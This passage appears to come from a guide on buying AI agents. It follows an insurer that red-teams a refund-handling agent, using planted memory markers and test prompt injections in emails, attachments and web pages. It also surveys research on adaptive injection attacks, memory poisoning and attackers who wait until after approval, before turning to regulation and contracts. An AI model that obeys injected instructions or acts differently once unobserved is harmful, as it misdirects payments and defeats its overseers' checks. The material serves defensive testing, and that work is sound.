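The insurer installs the product on an isolated server and changes only the settings that installation requires. If a programmer improved the settings first, the trial would test those changes instead of the vendor's defaults. The insurer records the framework and model versions and saves a copy of every setting.

All the data is fake. The test setup has a mailbox of claims from made-up customers and two staff accounts, one for motor claims and one for home claims. The refund tool connects to a stand-in payment service, which records each request but moves no money. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, used a similar arrangement to run 120 attack cases against personal assistant agents. They started each case on a fresh isolated machine and intercepted every outward action. The fresh start matters because a note the agent stores in one trial could change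 its behavior in the next.

To test a hosted product, the insurer would need a trial account with fake data and the vendor's written permission. It could not record traffic inside the vendor's servers, so it would still depend on the vendor's documents for that part.

Before the first run, the insurer writes down what counts as a failure, because people who already like a product tend to explain away bad results. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is a useful starting point. Its seven questions cover the agent's identity and permissions, its activity records, user control, the model's own safeguards, guardrails on tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. A team could answer yes to all seven without running anything, so the insurer turns each question into something it can observe. For example, "well-scoped credentials" becomes "a refund made with the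 payment key fails if the receiving account is not on the policy".

The insurer can also write tests by hand from its own refund rules. For the rule that refunds go only to the policyholder, it can test the agent with an email that requests payment to someone else. A project from the software company Red Hat, included in AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026), automates this step on a larger scale. From one policy document for a customer-service agent, the program extracted 27 risks and generated 31 attack scenarios, and ordinary code judged the outcomes.

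### Tools, credentials and network traffic

The insurer spends the first day checking the agent's tools and credentials, without running any attacks. It reads the tool list from the running agent, since the brochure may be incomplete, and finds 14 tools. The job needs only five, and the others include web browsing and a shell tool. For each tool, the insurer records whose account it uses, then tests the credential outside the agent on something it should not allow. The payment key allows refunds of any amount to any account. Refunds need approval when a claims handler is chatting with the agent, but not in scheduled runs, which is how the agent would process most emails.

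The insurer also records every network connection during a day of ordinary work and a night with no work. Because encryption hides what the agent sends, the insurer routes the test server's traffic through a relay that can decrypt it. Besides the model provider, the agent contacts a monitoring service, which receives the full text of every prompt. The vendor's documentation mentions only "usage analytics".

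The insurer has the code, so it can also scan it for flaws. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free scanner for agents written in Python. The scanner traces whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It also looks for exposed passwords and for MCP connections with overly broad permissions. On 22 code samples with 42 known flaws, it found 40 flaws and raised six false alarms. Semgrep and Bandit, two scanners built for ordinary programs, found 10 and 11 flaws with no false alarms. Semgrep found none of the ten flaws in MCP configurations.

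The same team built the scanner and the collection of flaws, so the scanner may work less well on code the team hasn't studied. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The scanner follows data only within a single function, so it won't connect a function that takes a bank account number from an email with another that sends the refund. It checks JavaScript and TypeScript code only with a simple text search. It never runs an attack on the agent, so it can't show whether the model would follow an instruction in an email. Like any scanner of its kind, it finds only the patterns in its rules, so it could easily miss a deliberate design choice such as Strands' shortcut for tool calls.

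Buyers can use one of its functions even without the agent's code. The function connects to a running MCP server, lists the server's tools and checks their descriptions for hidden instructions without running any of them. The insurer's scan takes seconds and finds the payment key stored in a readable configuration file.

### Planting a marker in memory

A marker is a harmless phrase that appears nowhere else, such as the name of a policy clause that does not exist. If it turns up later, it must have come from the test. The insurer plants one marker through the motor claims account and another in a customer's email, since outsiders can reach the agent's memory only through what the agent reads. The insurer then closes the session, processes some unrelated claims and asks the agent a question to which the marker would be relevant. It repeats the question from the home claims account.

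The unrelated claims in between make the test more realistic. In another project in AI Village's archive, text planted in a product listing affected a separate purchase the user made later.

The insurer also searches the stored files and databases directly, because an agent can store a note without mentioning it in an answer. In this trial, both markers reach the next session of the motor claims account, but neither appears in the home claims account or its part of the database. The handler's note is supposed to last, but the insurer does not want the agent to store a stranger's text as one of its own notes.

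The result holds only for the model in the trial. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) measured how often an attacker could plant something that would affect an agent later. The rate ranged from about 13 percent for GPT-5.4 to about 94 percent for a Qwen model. The attacker's framing of the text mattered much less, as the best and worst framings differed by about 15 percentage points. If the insurer changes the model, it has to repeat this test even if the framework stays the same.

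### Placing test instructions in each input

The agent reads emails, attachments, notes in customer records and, by default, web pages. In each of these, the insurer places test instructions meant to trigger a £1 refund to a test account, with a reference number that identifies the trial. Some are worded as orders, while others contain false information, such as a new account number for the customer. The insurer uses 60 differently worded versions for each type of input and runs them in scheduled mode, where the product has no approval gate.

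A trial counts as a failure only if the stand-in payment service receives a request with the reference number. The agent's written reply is a poor measure because it can suggest that an attack worked when it didn't, or the reverse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it from the user, so a normal-looking reply is weak evidence that an attack failed.

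The opposite error, counting failed attacks as successes, is just as easy to make. *SADF* (2026), a comparison of agent frameworks, first counted an attack as successful if words from it appeared in the agent's output. This gave success rates of 90 to 100 percent on two Claude models, but the models often quoted the attack while refusing it. Excluding refusals lowered the rates to 16 and 22 percent, so the first method had overstated success by a factor of four to six. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) avoids both errors by counting an attack only if the attacker's target appears in a real tool call.

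The insurer separately counts refunds that the model proposed and the framework blocked. These caused no harm, but their number shows how much the insurer relies on the block.

At the end of the trial, the insurer deletes the test customer with the product's delete function, restarts the server and searches every store for the markers. The table shows the results.

| Test | Result with the vendor's defaults | Change needed |
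|---|---|---|
| Tools | 14 on, five needed | Remove nine |
| Payment key | Any amount, any account, stored in a readable file | Replace it with a limited key and protect the file |
| Approval | Required in chats, absent in scheduled runs | Enforce limits in the payment service |
| Network | Full prompts sent to a monitoring service | Switch this off and block the address |
| Marker in a later session | Found, including the one from the email | Stop the agent from storing notes based on emails |
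| Marker in the other account | Not found | None |
| Instructions in emails | 0 of 60 led to a refund | See below |
| Instructions in attachments | 2 of 60 | See below |
| Instructions in customer records | 0 of 60 | See below |
| Instructions on web pages | 1 of 60 | Remove web browsing |
| Deletion | Marker still in the search index and traces | Add both to the deletion procedure |

### The statistics of clean trials

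Most of these results need no statistics. If the payment key accepts a refund to the wrong account once, it will do so again. But a model can respond differently to the same email, so 60 trials are only a sample of how the agent might behave.

Suppose each test email has the same unknown probability p of causing a refund. The probability that n independent trials all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which concerns early trials of medical treatments, gives the exact formula:

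p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this limit is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a study has suffered a particular side effect. For the insurer's 60 emails without a failure, the limit is 3/60, or 5 percent, so the trial is compatible with an agent that obeys one hostile email in 20.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in m independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At 1 percent per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 87 percent. The next table combines the two calculations.

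| Clean trials | Upper limit per attempt | Chance that 200 attempts succeed at least once, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | About 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 18% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | About 5% |

These are worst cases that the trial cannot rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. But the insurer would need about 12,000 clean trials for each type of input to show that an attacker who sends 200 emails has no more than a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to exclude a rate of 1 percent, and argues that tests of ordinary size give good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that manage networks, calls for a few hundred runs per condition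 to support a claim that a rate is below 1 percent.

The trials also have to be roughly independent, which repeating one test does not achieve. SADF recorded no successful memory poisoning in 240 runs across four frameworks. The rule of three would put the limit at about 1.25 percent, but those runs repeated only three different attacks, so they provide good evidence about those three and little evidence about others. The insurer wrote 60 versions for this reason, though versions written by the same person may still share a weakness.

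*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If the insurer's tester sent 60 crude requests for money, almost any recent model would probably produce 60 clean results. Kaur gives the example of a skilled testing campaign that would break 90 percent of unsafe agents but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. One such campaign that fails to break an agent is as much evidence of safety as a clean result from about 4,400 fixed prompts for a harm that occurs once in a thousand. The insurer may therefore learn more from two days with an experienced tester than from another thousand automated emails.

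### Why attackers who adapt weaken both calculations

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a real attacker revises the message after each failure. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned results from fixed sets of attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference on 1,024 web tasks. The researchers first tried one fixed injection per task, then revised it up to 63 times in response to the agent. The table shows three of the seven models. The third column gives the formula's prediction for 64 independent attempts, each with the original success rate.

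| Model | One fixed attempt | 64 attempts, predicted | 64 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |

For GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, revising the attack made it far more successful than the formula predicts. For Sonnet 5, the formula overestimated the attack's success, probably because a few tasks were easy to attack while no version worked on many others. The fixed test also ranked the models in the wrong order. A buyer who relied on it would have preferred Kimi K2 to Sonnet 5, although Kimi K2 was about three times as likely to be compromised by a persistent attacker.

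Attacks succeeded less often when they had to change something in an application. These attacks worked 7.9 percent of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.5 percent of the time against GPT-5.5. They are closer to the insurer's problem than attacks that get the agent to repeat false information.

Repeated attacks without much adaptation can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of first attempts and in 2.0 percent of cases within 15 attempts, compared with about 3 percent if the attempts had been independent. The insurer's 87 percent is therefore a rough guide, and only a test with repeated, adapted attempts can replace it. NIST, the US standards agency, also concluded from its experiments on agent hijacking that tests should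 adapt and count repeated attempts.

To make its own test harder without inventing new attacks, the insurer should start with attacks that have beaten strong models. In the public competition, attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

No trial before signing can detect an attacker who waits. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses one who leaves the agent alone until the buyer approves it. During the trial, the agent behaves exactly as it would without an attacker, so even a perfect test sees nothing wrong. Singh proves that the expected number of additional harmful events after approval can be at least

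H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Here H is the number of tasks that nobody inspects after approval, v is the rate of harm under attack, p is the normal rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum probability that an agent passes the test when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the insurer processes 1,000 claims without inspection, the attacker raises the rate of wrong refunds from 1 to 20 percent, and agents that are not under attack pass the test at least 95 percent of the time. The attacker can then cause about 180 additional wrong refunds. A stricter test reduces this harm only if more agents that are not under attack also fail it.

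The attacker needs continuing access to something the agent reads, as a repair garage that regularly sends invoices to the insurer would have. In Singh's simulated banking tasks, an attacker who waited for approval caused about two additional security violations in every four tasks afterwards. A monitor that could permanently withdraw approval reduced violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks, partly by stopping some of the tasks. The insurer therefore needs to keep checking refunds after the purchase and be able to switch off automatic refunds.

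### Do some frameworks resist attacks better?

After the two failures with attachments, the insurer might want to choose another framework. Published comparisons offer little help because their results conflict on which framework is safer.

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built the same university information system in AutoGen and CrewAI and tried 13 attacks on each with five models, for 130 cases. The agents refused 52.3 percent of the attacks with AutoGen and 30.8 percent with CrewAI. The researchers suggest that AutoGen's agents resist better because each one receives the full conversation, while CrewAI's central agent may pass on a summary that omits the warning signs. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only that feature.

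Several features of the study limit its value to the insurer. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The researchers ran each combination only once. One of the 13 "attacks" was a legitimate request for a student's data, although the gap is almost the same without it. The researchers counted an attack as successful even if a safeguard outside the agent stopped it, and some models invented a result without doing anything. Most importantly, the insurer's main concern is instructions hidden in outside content, but only one attack used them, and nearly all the attacks were requests typed by the user.

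SADF ranks the same two frameworks in the opposite order. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every framework, attacks succeeded in 11.9 percent of runs with CrewAI, 18.1 percent with LangChain, 20.0 percent with AutoGen and 31.1 percent with SmolAgents. Julie Brunias presented SADF at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, according to the schedule of AI Village, which organised the session. The original source is a public code repository that contains the attacks, results and logs.

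Each framework had 640 runs, but these were 32 attacks repeated 20 times, so the frameworks might rank differently with another set of 32. The model without a framework had a rate of 15.6 percent from only 32 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 32 percent, a range that includes the rates for all four frameworks. Callahan (2026), in *SADF*, reports a later total of 5,119 runs, in which the rate without a framework was 15.5 percent. This makes the baseline look more reliable, but there were still only 32 attacks, and the tools were simulated throughout.

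The repository also contains fabricated results from an earlier version, which are labelled as fabricated and no longer used. The current results come with terminal logs, and anyone can rerun the code. Given the earlier fabrication, a buyer should rerun it before relying on the figures.

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues) tested eight agent designs against 14 types of attack, using one Qwen model. LangGraph had the lowest rate of security failures and AutoGPT the highest, at 51 percent. The table compares results for frameworks that appear in more than one study.

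| Study | Model | AutoGen | CrewAI | LangChain or LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Husain | Average of five | 48% | 69% | Not tested |
| SADF | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 12% | 18% (LangChain) |
| Puppala and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Not tested | 48% | 29% (LangGraph) |

CrewAI's rate ranges from 12 to 69 percent because it also depends on the model, tools, prompts, settings, attacks and scoring. Puppala and colleagues found a gap of 22 percentage points between their best and worst designs. Loosening a single setting, such as the range of tools, the number of retries or the sandbox, raised the success of attacks that run code from 22 to 49 percent, and of attacks through delegation from 18 to 46 percent. Switching off permanent memory in two of the agents reduced failures from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35 percent.

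Wei and colleagues also held the model constant. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0 percent of cases in the OpenClaw framework and 48.6 percent in Nanobot. With 120 cases, that gap could be due to chance. The frameworks differed more in their weaknesses. Malicious skill files were the most dangerous input in OpenClaw, and email was the most dangerous in Nanobot. An insurer whose agent mainly reads email would care more about that difference than about the overall rate.

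*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest study of this question, ran 60,112 evaluations of bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusals, but did not cover injection. The type of scaffolding explained 0.5 percent of the variation in results, while the choice of test explained 15.1 percent. But one of the three types lowered safety scores by 7.3 points because it dropped the answer options when it divided multiple-choice questions among helpers. Gringras also found that scoring refusals by keywords would have changed four of the five findings he checked, much as crude scoring distorted SADF's first results.

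Even with one vendor's model, the kind of task can matter more than any of these gaps. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which show that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent had succeeded by the 200th. The insurer shouldn't rely on a figure from either setting for an agent that reads claims.

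The choice of framework can make a real difference in a particular set-up. SmolAgents did worse than CrewAI on the same attacks with the same model, and Callahan quotes an explanation from the repository that SmolAgents feeds intermediate tool results back into the model's context. But the insurer cannot tell from the published rates how another framework would perform with its tools and settings. If it has two candidates, it should run the same trial on both.

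### The decision

The insurer set three possible outcomes in advance. It would accept the product if the product passed every test. It would accept the product with changes if it could correct or contain each failure itself and the product then passed a second trial. It would reject the product if a serious failure depended on code or settings that only the vendor controlled.

The first outcome is unacceptable because the default payment key alone could cost the insurer more than the agent would save. The choice between the other two depends on whether the insurer can limit refunds without relying on the model.

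The payment service supports restricted keys, so the insurer's new key allows a refund only to the account on the policy, up to £200, and only once per policy per month. A claims handler must approve any other refund in the payment system, where the agent cannot approve its own requests. The insurer also removes the nine unneeded tools, blocks the monitoring service, stops the agent from storing notes based on emails, and adds the search index and traces to its deletion procedure.

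In the second trial, the insurer tests the new limits with a wrong account, an amount of £201 and a second refund in the same month. The payment service refuses all three. Because ordinary code enforces these rules, reading them and running a few such tests provides stronger evidence than hundreds of clean emails. The agent has not become harder to fool, and one of 60 new attachments still leads it to request a refund to the test account, but this time the payment service blocks the request.

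A dishonest policyholder could still persuade the agent to pay a small refund that the policy does not cover. At the 5 percent limit from the first trial, 200 hostile emails would cause about ten wrong refunds, or up to £2,000. With the monthly limit, one policyholder can get no more than £200 a month, however many emails they send. The insurer compares this possible loss with the cost of having handlers approve every refund and decides that it can bear the loss.

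The insurer therefore accepts the product with changes. If the payment service had offered only unrestricted keys, the insurer would have rejected automatic refunds and considered the agent only for drafting replies. The approval applies to the tested versions of the framework and the model, so after an update to either, the agent goes back to drafting refunds for handlers until it passes the trial again. A handler also checks a random sample of automatic refunds each week and can switch off the automatic refund feature without asking the vendor.

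## What do official guidance, law and contracts require?

The insurer had to decide how much its agent could refund and to whom. Governments have begun to publish non-binding advice on such decisions. The laws that bind vendors cover only some products and uses, and the EU's rule on default settings does not apply until December 2027. For now, a buyer's protection comes mostly from its contract and the limits it sets on the agent.

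### The joint agency guidance

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) dates it to 1 May. The guidance is general advice with no legal force.

The agencies want an agent that is uncertain to stop by default and refer the matter to a person. If the clerk's agent finds two suppliers with almost the same name, it should ask which one to pay. A framework that by default picks the likelier supplier and carries on does not follow this guidance.

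Organisations should also keep a list of approved tools and versions and restrict the agent to it. The agencies ask for tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive wording, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The agencies also recommend a register of trusted outside components and refer buyers to CISA's minimum elements for a software bill of materials.

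An organisation should deploy an agent gradually. It gives the agent little access and autonomy at first, adds more as it learns how the agent behaves, and takes some away after a failure. The clerk's agent might spend a month searching and summarising, then draft replies, and only later prepare payments for approval.

Some of the other recommendations concern defaults that a reviewer can check directly. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agent should not be able to write to its own logs, and a person should have to approve any request to delete them. The framework should check permissions at every call. In one of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who later takes over its scheduling component can use sensitive account functions.

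The guidance contains more than 100 unranked recommendations. Some, such as giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, are for developers to carry out, and a small company can't add them to a product it buys. But each part names its main audience, so a reviewer can turn the parts for developers and vendors into questions and use the part on operating agents as the company's own task list.

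### The advice on low-risk tasks

The agencies write in their introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Vendors sell agents for much more than such tasks. Law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Agentic AI* (2026) cites forecasts that businesses would let agents carry out financial transactions, place orders and screen job applicants during 2026. On 2 December, law firm Mayer Brown's *Managing Data Governance Risks Of Agentic AI* (2026) reported that companies were rapidly deploying agents for contract review and procurement. The agencies themselves begin by noting that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure.

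The guidance is also inconsistent on this point. The agencies conclude by advising organisations to deploy agents in steps, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks can follow. They also recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) adopts this milder reading.

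The milder reading fits the document as a whole better, but the document still contains the stricter sentence. Read strictly, the advice rules out both agents because both handle sensitive information. The insurer's £200 limit made each refund a low-risk action, but claims emails still contain customers' personal details, and the clerk's mailbox contains bank details.

A company that goes ahead anyway should record that it departed from the advice, why it did so, and who in the company owns the risk. It can still follow the agencies in putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. A payment, for example, is usually harder to reverse than a drafted reply. The agencies also suggest considering whether a company could simplify or drop a repetitive task. If the clerk sends the same reminder every month, a scheduled email will do it without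 a model.

### Binding rules and their dates

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | What a buyer may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting** | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Since 11 September 2026 | Warnings about flaws that attackers are using |
| **EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties** | The same manufacturers | From 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings and security updates |
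| **EU AI Act** | Companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them | In stages since 2 February 2025 | Instructions, documentation and logs for high-risk uses |
| **EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** | Financial firms, and their suppliers through contracts | Since 17 January 2025 | Audit, incident and exit terms |
| **US memorandum M-25-22** | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | New tenders since autumn 2025 | Limits on data use and lock-in |

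The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating defaults. Annex I, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), requires manufacturers to sell products "with a secure by default configuration" unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. The Annex does not specify whether an agent may start with a shell tool switched on. The duty depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so two vendors could reach different answers. The Act's dates are in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

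Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends on how the software is delivered. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, the Act covers software that the customer runs, along with any remote service from the manufacturer that the software needs for one of its functions. It would therefore normally cover a commercial coding agent on a developer's laptop. It does not cover software that customers only open in a browser, so many low-code builders and hosted agents fall outside it.

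The Act does not cover open-source software whose makers earn no money from it, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The duty should prevent defaults like PraisonAI's open server, but it would not apply to a version that nobody monetises. LangGraph's status is less clear, because free software can count as commercial if the manufacturer uses it to earn money from other services, and LangChain sells a hosted service for running LangGraph agents. A buyer would need legal advice to establish whether the Act covers LangGraph.

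Foundations and companies that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use count as "stewards" and have lighter duties. Their limited reporting duties start in December 2027, and they are not allowed to put the EU's CE conformity mark on the software.

A company gets more protection when it buys a commercial product that contains an open-source framework than when it downloads the framework for its own use, because the product's manufacturer must exercise due diligence. This can include checking the framework's update history and looking for known flaws. If the manufacturer finds a flaw, it must fix the flaw and tell the framework's maintainers.

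The reporting duty already applies, including to products that were on the market before it began. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification, both counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

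This duty does not cover a flaw that only researchers have exploited. As far as anyone has reported, that describes most of the framework flaws that researchers presented in 2026, so a manufacturer could have fixed them without telling customers. A buyer that wants to hear about such flaws needs a contract term requiring the manufacturer to disclose them.

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains that the provider may have to test the system, document it, keep technical records and supply instructions. The deployer decides how to use the system, follows those instructions, informs the people affected and manages what goes into the system. The heaviest duties concern high-risk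 uses, such as employment and lending, so they apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not to one that looks up invoices.

Under the EU AI Act, a buyer can also become a provider if it gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose, such as ranking applicants. It would then owe the testing and documentation it expected from the vendor. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A reviewer should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text.

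DORA requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to include contract terms on help during incidents, the return of data and the right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs audit rights and an exit plan. Software downloaded from a public repository has no supplier who could sign such terms. In October 2025, New York's financial regulator issued guidance that also calls for audit rights and for terms on AI use in vendor contracts, according to Mayer Brown.

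Memorandum M-25-22 from the US Office of Management and Budget directs federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in and to stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent. Private companies gain no rights from the memorandum or from DORA. But a vendor that sells to a bank or a federal agency has probably agreed to such terms already, and other customers can ask for the same ones.

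### Voluntary standards

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre has worked on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. In December 2025, NIST published a draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. JD Supra's *When AI Agents Misbehave* describes the draft's three subjects as securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. None of this is binding, and in November Mayer Brown still described standards for agents as emerging. If a vendor says its agent "follows NIST", the buyer should ask which document, version and settings the vendor means.

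OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is also voluntary. Its ten risks are:

- hijacking of the agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected execution of code
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- failures that cascade from one agent to others
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

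A reviewer can use the list to check whether a vendor's threat model omits a type of attack. The list has no pass mark, and a vendor can address all ten risks in its documentation while leaving the payment tool enabled.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 threats. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3 percent. Coverage was weakest for unpredictable agent behavior and data leaks. The 65.3 percent figure is hard to interpret because, according to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any one category. The researchers used generative AI to draw up the threats, and a certified specialist reviewed them. The comparison supports using more than one checklist, but it can't show that following any of them prevents attacks.

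Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight through a contract. Many technology contracts require the supplier to follow "good industry practice". Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, which deals with UK law, suggests that for agents this might include incremental deployment, tests before release and incident logs. A customer could cite the joint guidance or OWASP's list as evidence of what a competent supplier does. The argument is stronger if the contract names the documents.

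### Contract terms for agents

The word "agent" has a legal meaning that may not apply to AI products. A human agent can bind the person or company they act for, under rules that courts have developed over centuries. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott argues that an AI agent is a tool, "not the common law agent" of its developer or user (reported in Mik, 2026, *A Warning on Agentic AI*). Another scholar, Noam Kolt, bases a framework for governing AI agents on agency law principles, according to JD Supra. Because the question is unsettled, a buyer should put in writing who bears which loss rather than rely on the word "agent".

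Standard software contracts usually put the loss on the customer. Clifford Chance finds that suppliers typically provide their service "as is", disclaim responsibility for what the agent does, exclude indirect losses and limit their total liability to the fees. Suppose the accounts department pays £500 a month and its agent sends £40,000 to the wrong account. With a limit of one year's fees, the supplier would owe at most £6,000 even if a fault in the agent caused the error, and the exclusions could reduce that to nothing.

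An ordinary contract definition of a security incident covers unauthorised access to a system. It may not cover a hostile email that leads the agent to misuse its own permissions, because every login was valid. Mayer Brown therefore suggests considering whether the definition includes prompt injection, memory poisoning, privilege escalation and misaligned behaviour. Misaligned behaviour is the hardest of these to agree on, since a vendor may call it a known limitation of the technology. The parties can avoid that argument by defining an incident by its result, such as any payment, deletion or disclosure outside the agent's agreed authority, so that the vendor has to give notice whatever the cause.

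**Limits on actions.** Mayer Brown recommends an "authorized action profile" that states the agent's purpose, the systems it may use, what it may do alone, what needs approval and what it must never do. For the accounts agent, the profile could allow searches and drafts, require approval for each payment, and prohibit changes to suppliers' bank details. The contract can also require technical limits, such as read-only access by default, a transaction limit and a way to undo changes. It should state that an action outside the profile is a breach, or the vendor may argue that the product worked as designed.

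Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) advises vendors to use such a schedule so that they don't become responsible for everything an agent might do. It adds that the schedule can say how a customer's adjustments affect the vendor's warranties. A buyer that plans to change unsafe defaults should list those changes there, because tightening a setting could otherwise give the vendor a reason to withdraw a warranty.

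The contract should require the vendor to give notice of new tools, new connections, changed defaults and a new model, and say how far in advance of each change the notice must arrive. Vendors often answer that they can't promise this for a model they buy from someone else. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* accepts that a vendor may be unable to guarantee how another company's model will behave, but points out that the vendor controls what the agent may do, how it protects customer data and what records it keeps.

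The article compares this with early cloud contracts, in which suppliers tried to avoid responsibility for failures by the cloud companies they used. Customers objected that the suppliers had chosen those companies and built their products on them. Suppliers eventually accepted more responsibility, helped by backup systems, insurance and higher prices. Models are a harder case because a change can affect the agent's judgment while the service stays online. For example, an agent that issues credits to customers may become more generous overnight without any outage. The article therefore proposes prompt notice of model changes, tests of the replacement model, and a right for the customer to reduce the agent's authority or suspend it until the tests are complete.

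**Logs and audit rights.** Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues For Agentic Managed Services* (2026) lists records that a customer may need, including tool use, model versions, exceptions and human interventions. The customer should specify the format and how long records are kept, because investigating a payment may require logs from months earlier. An audit right should cover the agent's configuration and test results as well as the vendor's offices and policies. Vendors can reasonably protect their methods, and the contract can limit access to what the customer needs to oversee the agent, answer regulators and handle incidents.

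The **deletion** term should cover each of the six stores where an agent may keep information and set a date for deleting backups. It should also bind the vendor's suppliers. Mondaq warns that the model provider may hold prompts, documents and logs, and may use them for training under terms the customer never negotiated.

**Liability.** The buyer should estimate its largest plausible loss and compare it with the vendor's liability limit. It can ask for a higher limit for actions outside the profile, or for an indemnity, a promise to cover claims from third parties such as a supplier who received a wrong order. Mayer Brown proposes that the party that chose a technology should be responsible for that choice. Under this proposal, a vendor that picked the model remains responsible for its service. If the customer insisted on a particular model, the vendor is excused for failures the model causes,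 provided it gave a warning beforehand.

Without such terms, the parties may argue over a general phrase. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer who asks an agent to buy ten chairs at $100 each, but the agent buys one chair 1,000 times. The customer would have to show gross negligence to recover more than the liability limit. A $1,000 spending limit in the purchasing system would have prevented the dispute.

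To leave a vendor, a customer needs enough time to move and its instructions, memory, logs and settings in a format that another product can read. Mayer Brown recommends transferring the whole workflow, including approval rules and procedures, because an exported agent is of little use without them. If the contract lets the customer leave after an unacceptable change, it should also provide for a refund of prepaid fees. Otherwise, a customer with two years left on its contract may keep using an agent it no longer trusts.

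### Terms that some buyers cannot obtain

A small company buying a standard product will usually get the vendor's standard terms. Clifford Chance says that negotiation may not be an option for off-the-shelf tools, though it expects suppliers' commitments to improve as they did for earlier online software. A user of free open-source code normally has only a licence, which disclaims warranties and does not oblige anyone to provide support. The table shows what each can do instead.

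| Term | Small buyer of a hosted product | User of open-source code |
|---|---|---|
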